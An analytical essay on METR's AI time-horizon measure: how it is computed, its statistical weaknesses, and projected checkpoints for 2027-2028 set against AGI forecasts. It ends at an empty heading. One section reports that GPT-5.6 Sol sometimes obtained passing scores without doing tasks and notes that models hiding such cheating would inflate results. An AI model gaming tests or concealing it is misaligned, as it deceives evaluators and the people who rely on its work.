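# AI task-horizon checkpoints for 2026 to 2028 and how far they should move AGI forecasts

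## What a time horizon measures and what the two camps expect

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, so it can run commands, write code, test it and try again. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model tested, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that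 METR's November 2026 update put the best models at about a work week (40 hours), with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

Forecasters looking at this trend predict very different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Some expect it within a few years and others in the 2040s or later. Whether the time horizon can help settle this disagreement depends partly on how METR measures it.

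### Timing people, then fitting a curve

For the 2025 paper, METR put together a fixed set of 170 tasks (a task suite) that take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes about 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

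METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt these tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026) that some people take much longer than others and METR did not want them to dominate the estimate.

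The calculation leaves out failed human attempts, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR (2026) defends this choice in a January note by one of the paper's main authors, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the failures included and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. METR had no human timings for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

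The agents then attempt the same tasks several times each (six, in METR's current procedure), and a program scores the result. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. METR now has a success rate for every task and a human time to go with it, and fits this curve for each agent:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log2(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are the two numbers the fit estimates. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and rises as success gets more likely. A larger a means a stronger agent overall, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

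Suppose an agent passes 77% of the tasks that take people 32 minutes and 23% of the tasks that take 512 minutes. A real fit uses the whole suite, but two points are enough to draw a line. The log-odds are log(0.77/0.23), about 1.2, at 32 minutes and about −1.2 at 512 minutes. They fall by 2.4 over the four doublings from 32 to 512, so b is 0.6. Since 32 is 2 to the power 5, a is 1.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds reach zero, so log2(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7 and t is 128 minutes, a little over two hours. For the 80% horizon, the log-odds must equal log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, so log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 4.7, and t is roughly 26 minutes.

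So the same agent has a horizon of two hours or 26 minutes, depending on the success rate required. This ratio of about five is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A weakness of the method is that two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR points out that an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve flattens.

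The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it holds only roughly. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Any checkpoint for 2026 to 2028 lies far above the flat stretch, so this is more of a problem for interpreting past results than new ones.

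The horizon estimate for a single model is imprecise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. We therefore learn almost nothing when a model lands 20% above or below a forecast. The trend is more certain, because every model faces the same tasks, and a suite that is too easy raises all their horizons together. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations tried moved the doubling time by as much as 10%.

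### Why human time

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people who already have the skill, not by how few people can do them. Filan questioned this choice with an example. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, but he thought the equation was surely harder. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models could already solve Olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet they failed at tasks only a little harder than booking a flight, and measuring difficulty by rarity of skill misses that. The time a skilled person needs is closer to a count of the steps someone has to get right in a row. Rein thinks this may be nearer to agency in general, though he called it an open area.

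I find no obvious flaw in that as a choice of measure, but it does mean

 that a horizon can grow long in a field where the expertise comes cheap to a language model, and stay short where it does not.

### What the number does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists common misreadings of the time horizon. The first is that an agent with an eight-hour horizon works alone for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and look fewer things up.

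The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task also has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task.

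The horizon also doesn't cover all intellectual work, since METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein said METR focuses on these fields because the dangers it worries about involve them, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the answers. METR's January note puts the horizon for mathematics at about the same level as in these fields, but 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes.

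METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, because the people it times have no background on the project. Most professionals remember earlier conversations, know the code and know what has already gone wrong. Kwa and colleagues measured how much difference this background makes, using a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At that ratio, a two-hour task for a freelancer would take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes. If the ratio also held for much longer tasks, which it may well not, a horizon of a full work week would match two to eight hours of a maintainer's time.

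This is one of three reasons METR gives why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day. The others are that the tasks cover a narrow range of fields and that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The January note adds that some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, according to the note, because an agent that fails less often may fail in ways that take longer to clean up.

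The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear at the lengths that matter for 2028. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, and METR's note says the suite had no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a person. According to the note, the existing tasks can't settle whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none.

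### The generalists

Generalist forecasters are people with strong records across many subjects. The best known are the superforecasters, who earned the name through unusual accuracy on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research finding that their accuracy persisted over several years. It is harder to know how well that skill carries over to predicting when a technology decades away will arrive.

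The current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveys a standing panel of superforecasters and experts, the latter including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against human performance in 2025. It must do so in all sectors and on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

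The median expert answered 2050, slightly later than the median superforecaster's 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption gives 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% sometime in the 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but "AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel believes.

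The same people who gave late dates for AGI expected the horizon to grow quickly. The median superforecaster thought an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. That leaves about 19 years between the superforecasters' dates for an eight-hour horizon on software tasks and for AGI. The superforecasters were also too cautious about the near term. They predicted an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, but METR credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

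### The insiders

Insider forecasters are AI company staff and people close to the field who mostly place AGI within a few years. The largest recent sample comes from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic staff and a sample of US adults expect AI to be able to do by 2030. Among staff, 91% expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

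PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that in August 2026, 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments answered an internal poll, and a polling firm put mostly the same questions to 10,980 adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI could do at the time, so they differ mainly over what comes next. The staff answers are not a company forecast. The employees' financial and career stakes in AI are a reason to discount their optimism, but not too far, because they see new models earlier than almost anyone else.

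The two surveys asked about different milestones, so the gap between 2030 and 2047 doesn't measure how much they disagree. Anthropic asked when AI could technically match a skilled expert at particular tasks, whether or not anyone puts it to use. The institute asked when AI would beat top professionals in every desk job, at a limited price, to the satisfaction of a majority of its panel. A system could make a prize-winning discovery in chemistry and still be a poor substitute for a good school administrator, so someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2047. The question about people's own jobs is closer to the institute's, but it covers only one AI company, where much of the work resembles METR's tasks.

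### Why the horizon is a candidate test

The two camps are so far apart that they need something to check before the 2040s, and the time horizon is a reasonable choice. METR measures it often. In 2026 it added new models to its chart in February, April and May, and published a larger update in November. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so people can understand what a month would mean without knowing the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues chose one work month (167 hours) as a landmark because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and because an AI that could work at that length might pick up the background knowledge that agents lack. Most important, the camps disagree about where the horizon trend leads. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group close to the field, built its original model on METR's horizons. The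 model forecast when an AI would be so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using the AI. According to METR's January note, changing one setting in that model, how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before, can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

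## Choosing the measurement to count from

A horizon checkpoint is a starting value doubled some number of times. Starting from 80 hours instead of 40 therefore doubles every later checkpoint, whatever the growth rate. METR's figures for the best models of the past year run from about five hours to about forty. They come from two task suites, METR corrected its formula partway through, and for one model the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs.

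| Model | When METR reported it | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 (TH1.1 value early 2026) | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (corrected value March) | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | no reliable upper end |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | TH2 | about 40 h | none with the rounded figure |

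The Opus 4.5 row comes from METR's release of its second suite, TH1.1, which predates a correction on 3 March 2026. That correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the corrected value should be between 4 hours 16 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. The Opus 4.6 row already includes the correction, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it was using.

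The number in the last row is more rounded than the others. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The figure of about a work week comes from the news outlet The Information, which Faisal cites.

The table also has gaps. METR warns against reading its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and after the May update it still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. "The best model" on any date therefore means the best one METR has measured, which may be some way behind the best model in use.

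The intervals are very wide. For Opus 4.6, the upper bound is 12 times the lower bound, a gap of about 3.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that gap is 13 months of progress, so we can't place the model on the trend to within a year from this result alone.

### How TH1.1 ran out of hard tasks

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks. It also dropped 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could too easily pass without doing the work. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. The estimates also became tighter, with the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

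Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that METR needed much longer tasks, because most of those used to measure the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less.

Saturation is a bigger problem for a time horizon than for an ordinary test score. On a saturated exam, everyone scores close to 100%, which shows that the exam was too easy. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. Once an agent passes more than half of even the longest tasks, the fit still produces a horizon, but only by extending the curve beyond the data.

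Suppose an agent passes 90% of a suite's one-hour tasks and three of its five 16-hour tasks. The log-odds of success are 2.2 at one hour and 0.41 at 16 hours, so they fall by about 0.45 with each of the four doublings in task length. At that rate they reach zero after another 0.9 doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at 30 hours. If the agent had passed only two of the five, the same calculation would give about 10 hours. If it had passed four, the log-odds would fall so slowly that they would take another 6.8 doublings to reach zero, and the horizon would be about 1,800 hours, most of a work year. Each of these results differs from the next by a single task. METR fits the curve to the whole suite rather than just two points, so its estimates vary less, but they become unstable for the same reason.

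Failures on easy tasks can also inflate the 50% horizon. Alexander Barry examined this in a note for METR published in March 2026. Agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person only a minute or two. METR's curve gives a strong agent almost no chance of failing such tasks, so fitting these failures flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6, then the top model on METR's chart, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one.

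The mistake that METR corrected in March worked in a similar way. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. Nobody had reason to notice while the best models' horizons were in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, because plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point constrained the curve.

Barry also fitted eleven other kinds of curve to the Opus 4.6 results. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and some didn't assume a fixed shape. The reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon, and for recent models they lowered METR's estimate by up to 35%. Barry tested the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the omitted family. The curve that predicted best gave every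 model the same slope and put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

That is a substantial reduction, but the reduced estimate is still within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Because there are so few long tasks, the horizon depends heavily on which kinds of work they include.

The 50% horizon measured for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on whether public tasks are included. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. When Barry used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but the Opus 4.6 horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five tasks that TH1.1 takes from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems in which the agent has to make something run better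 or faster. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one of these tasks and succeeded 25% of the time on another, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on both.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimization problems. That seems right, but the result is then harder to use as a starting point, because Opus 4.6 gained almost five hours of horizon by happening to be good at one sort of task. There is no reason to expect the next model to have the same strength.

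### What TH2 adds, and the cost of estimating human times

METR's November update used a new suite, TH2. According to Faisal, it includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, along with a few judgment tasks that people have to score. A count from late 2026 needs the longer tasks because a 40-hour horizon would exceed the longest task in TH1.1, whereas TH2 has tasks around that length for an agent to pass or fail.

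TH2's drawback is that most of its human times are estimates. This was already true of the long tasks in TH1.1, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. About half of the human attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original paper failed. If that held for a 40-hour task, and failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, METR would have to pay for about 320 hours of skilled work to get four successful timings of that one task.

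METR's March note has the best evidence on the accuracy of time estimates, because some tasks had both an estimate made in advance and successful human attempts to compare it with. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true time, as judged from those attempts. Timing a single person was only somewhat better, with 80% of attempts within a factor of 3. The main advantage of timing is that METR can average over several people. On Barry's figures, the average of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true time in 80% of cases. These comparisons come mostly from tasks that people finished, and estimates for work lasting weeks could well be worse.

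Random errors in estimated task lengths also bias the results at the top of the range. Suppose METR records a task at 25 hours. It may really take 25 hours, or it may be a 12-hour task that someone overestimated. It could also be a 50-hour task that someone underestimated, but a suite with a ceiling at 30 hours has few or no 50-hour tasks. The tasks at the top are therefore overestimated more often than underestimated, so the strongest models get credit for longer work than they did.

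Barry tried to measure this bias by adding known amounts of random error to the human times and recording how the horizon changed as the error grew. Barry then extended that relationship back to estimate the horizon if the human times had no error. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, down from 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only private tasks, it was 5 hours 20 minutes. Four different curves, which had disagreed before the adjustment, now all gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes on the full suite.

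The agreement is encouraging, but the adjustment is uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. The note gives a range of 0 to 60% for the reduction in frontier models' horizons. In a cruder check, Barry counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. A few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated therefore can't explain the long horizons.

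Forecasters can tolerate much of this error, because a checkpoint compares two measurements. Suppose METR's estimators overstate every human time in TH2 by a factor of two. The true November horizon is then 20 hours instead of 40, and a later measurement of 160 hours should be 80. The horizon has grown fourfold either way, so the error cancels out as long as both measurements use the same suite.

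ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from 29 November 2026 supports this. METR's standard calculation treats each task's human completion time as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no human completed successfully, and carried that uncertainty into the horizons and the doubling time. The intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. The systematic error of a factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier is much more serious. It would make November's figure of "a work week" anything from 17 to 92 hours, but would hardly change the doubling time.

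There is one kind of error that does not cancel, and it is an error that grows with the length of the task. Write the recorded human time as T and the true time as t, and suppose that

T = c · t^k

Here c is a constant exaggeration, and k is above 1 if the exaggeration gets worse for longer tasks. Dividing one horizon by another removes c but not k, so every true doubling shows up as k doublings on METR's chart. If estimators exaggerate twice as much each time the task gets ten times longer, k is 1.3, and a horizon that appears to double every 3.6 months is really doubling every 4.7 months.

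The recorded times for long tasks could also be too short for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish sooner, and has asked METR for the data to check. If METR did, the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. For TH2, overestimated times seem the bigger worry, since most of them do not come from watching anybody work. A checkpoint on METR's own chart can be forecast from the growth in recorded hours without settling this. The true hours matter only when a forecaster wants to say what the result means for real work.

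### Does longer keep meaning harder?

Even with perfect human times, a horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for an agent in some regular way. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, the Berkeley statisticians who found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, tested this in October 2026. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data, as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer. All the AI models shared the same curve.

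They then split the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four of them and predicted results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and the flexible curve beat the straight line on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

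Two other points in the paper bear more directly on where to start counting. The first is that an agent's repeated runs of a task tend to give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, an agent would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. An agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so METR learns much less from running one task six times than from running six different tasks. On TH1.1, thirty runs on the five longest tasks give little more information than five observations would.

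Nobody knows whether the regular relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the old line, and suggest there may be more flat or steep stretches ahead. If tasks of 40 and 150 hours turn out almost equally hard for an agent, a modest improvement could carry the best models from one to the other in a couple of months. If difficulty rises sharply in that range, the same improvement would look like a stall. Their method could detect either case once METR has enough results on TH2. A forecaster who sees one surprising jump before then should wait for that analysis.

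### One model, three horizons

All the statistical corrections look small next to the uncertainty in the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of its runs, the model cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Depending on how those runs are scored, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace.

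Each way of scoring runs that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures is the natural rule for anyone who wants the work done, but it may understate what the model can do, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as successes gives credit for work that wasn't done. Leaving them out could skew the sample toward tasks the model finds easy, because it may be more inclined to cheat when it is stuck.

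If there has to be one number, I would count runs that game the test as failures. A horizon is meant to measure the length of work an agent can be trusted to finish half the time, and an employer who asks for a piece of software gets nothing from a clever way of passing the test. That reasoning is about usefulness, so someone worried about what a model is capable of might reasonably look at the higher figures as well, though both 71 and 270 hours are far beyond the longest task in TH1.1.

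Scores also depend on how much of the cheating METR detects. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review before deciding on the final scores. Any cheating they miss counts as a success. Measured horizons will therefore rise if models get better at hiding cheating and fall if METR gets better at finding it, even if the models' ability stays the same. The statistical intervals would not reflect either change.

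Forecasters should fix a checkpoint's scoring rule before the result comes in. Otherwise, one who expected fast progress could cite METR's figure of 270 hours, while one who expected a slowdown could cite METR's figure of 11.3 hours. If no rule was chosen in advance and a future model passes the checkpoint under one rule but not another, it is best to treat the result as uninformative.

### Why the count starts at 40 hours

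A starting measurement and a later result should come from the same suite and use the same scoring rule, and each should be based on several models.

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shows why measurements need to come from a common suite. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed most of these changes to the different tasks and to chance. Its switch to new software for running the tests made a relatively small difference. Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, growth since 2023 looked about 20% faster on the new suite.

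Mixing TH1.1 with TH2 could be even more misleading. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and the best models had one of about 40 hours in November. That is 1.7 doublings in nine months, or one every 5.2 months. A reader could easily conclude that progress had slowed, even though the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months according to the November update. Using Barry's adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 instead of 12 hours shortens the doubling time to 3.8 months and removes nearly all of the apparent slowdown.

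Several models are needed because a single model can happen to be unusually good at some of the tasks in the suite, as Opus 4.6 was at RE-Bench. If models from two or three developers get similar results, unusual strength on one type of task is a much less likely explanation. Errors in the suite itself remain, since all the models are tested on it, but they mostly cancel when the later result comes from the same suite.

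By these standards, none of the earlier rows in the table makes a good starting point. Opus 4.5 is too old, since a year of fast progress has followed it. Opus 4.6 has an exact figure, but it comes from the edge of a saturated suite and depends heavily on a few tasks. Mythos Preview has only a lower limit of "at least 16 hours", which can show that a forecast was too low but can't be extrapolated into a prediction by applying a number of doublings.

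The November measurement is the best available because it is the most recent, comes from a suite with longer tasks, and describes a group of recent models that includes GPT-6 Astra. Its weaknesses are that the human times are estimated and the result is rounded. "About a work week" could easily mean 32 hours or 50. Either is about a third of a doubling away from 40 hours, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

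The count should start from the uncorrected 40 hours, because future results will also arrive as METR's headline figures, without the correction. Comparing them with a lowered starting value would build in growth that never happened. Most of Barry's corrections did lower the horizon, and the 25 to 40% reduction that the March note suggests for Opus 4.6 would bring the TH2 figure down to 24 to 30 hours. But there is little basis for applying that percentage to TH2, because the note dealt with a different suite, at a point where that suite had almost run out of tasks.

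METR plots each model by its release date, but the work-week figure here takes the date of the update that reported it. The models were already public by 20 November, so the true starting date is somewhat earlier. At the recent pace, each month of delay makes the starting value about 20% too low for its date. November is still more convenient, because it reflects what an outsider could know at the time, and later results will also come with a delay.

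Every checkpoint that follows therefore starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, measured on TH2. If METR revises that figure or replaces the suite, the checkpoints should be recalculated from the new value before anyone compares a result with them.

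## What an unbroken trend predicts for 2027 and 2028

If the 50% horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length t months after November 2026 is

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d)

H0 is the starting horizon of 40 hours and d is the doubling time in months, so the horizon is 80 hours after d months and 160 after 2d. The doubling time soon matters far more than the starting value because it is in the exponent. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows 3.3-fold in one year and about 11-fold in two, compared with 10-fold and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

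METR has reported both doubling times, so someone who expects "the trend to continue" through November 2028 could mean a horizon of 430 hours or 4,060 hours.

### Why the doubling times differ

When METR released TH1.1 in early 2026, it fitted the trend over three periods on each suite:

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days, with TH1 values for the three oldest models |
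| Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

METR rounds the top row to seven months. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues then gave about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports.

The doubling time gets shorter down the table because growth sped up. Each figure comes from the slope of one straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, so a line that starts in 2019 averages slow years with fast ones. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the trend may have accelerated in 2024, but the evidence was weak. Without the tasks that take people under a minute, the pace from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the pace since 2019.

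The choice of suite makes no difference to the top row, partly because METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. Small shifts in the recent points barely change the slope of a line that covers six years, but they change it quite a lot when the line covers only two or three.

Short periods also contain few models. METR's TH1.1 estimates covered 14 models, compared with 33 for TH1. The 95% interval for the TH1.1 trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gave no interval for the trend since 2024. At the extreme, a trend can rest on two models. Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, which is a doubling time of two months. Using the 7 hours 11 minutes that Opus 4.6 got on private tasks instead of the 12 hours gives a doubling time of nearly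 five months.

Estimates can change quickly for the same reason. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, and thought progress was only a little faster than before. Within months, results from newer models on the same suite had lowered METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 to 109 days.

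*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides better evidence that the speed-up was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, including METR's TH1.1 horizon, and scored each curve on how well it predicted later results, mainly those up to six months ahead. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

The curve that did best on those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For the time horizon, the lines are straight on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves also did well, so growth may have changed pace once, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, or it may still be accelerating.

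If the growth rate changed once, an "unbroken" trend most naturally means that the recent pace continues. The seven-month doubling time includes years before companies were training reasoning models, and returning to it now would mean that growth had slowed to about half its current speed. It is still worth keeping as a second version of the trend, because it held on average for six years and the recent pace has a much shorter record.

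### The checkpoints

Starting from 40 hours, the formula gives these 50% horizons:

| Date | Months from start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 7 | 154 hours | 80 hours |
| November 2027 | 12 | 400 hours | 131 hours |
| June 2028 | 19 | 1,550 hours | 262 hours |
| November 2028 | 24 | 4,060 hours | 431 hours |

In June 2027, the task horizons predicted by the two paces still differ by less than a factor of two, which is well within the uncertainty for a single model. They differ by a factor of three by November 2027 and by a factor of more than nine by November 2028.

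Rearranging the formula gives the date at which the horizon reaches some length L:

t = d · log2(L / H0)

A work month (167 hours) is 2.06 doublings above 40 hours. The horizon reaches it in 7.4 months at the recent pace, around the start of July 2027, or in 14.4 months at the long-run pace, about the end of January 2028. A work year (2,000 hours) is 5.64 doublings above 40 hours. The horizon reaches it around August 2028 at the recent pace and in early 2030 at the long-run pace.

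If METR revises the starting value, the arrival dates move by d · log2(new value / old value), where d is the doubling time. Starting from 80 hours would bring them forward by 3.6 months at the recent pace or 7 months at the long-run pace. Starting from 24 hours, the low end of what Barry's corrections would suggest, would lower every horizon in the table by 40% and push the dates back by 2.7 or 5.2 months. The starting value therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects slow growth, because each doubling takes longer.

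A new suite could have the same effect. If a successor to TH2 raised the best models' horizons by 55%, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, the starting value would be 62 hours and the work month would arrive 2.3 months sooner at the recent pace, even though no model had improved. The last row of the table, 4,060 hours or two work years, is far beyond anything METR has tested, and measuring a horizon that long would take tasks of about the same length.

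In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month trend and projected that the horizon would reach one work month between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach one work month most of a year before that range begins, even at the long-run pace.

The projection fell behind because growth sped up soon after it was made. The best models at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to 6 hours by November 2026, 20 months later. METR's actual figure was 40 hours, more than six times higher, which requires a doubling every 3.6 months. METR changed its task suite twice during that period, so the exact match with the recent pace is partly luck. But the new tasks would have to inflate horizons more than sixfold to explain the whole difference, and the move from TH1 to TH1.1 changed no recent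 model's estimate by nearly that much.

### Do other benchmarks show the same growth?

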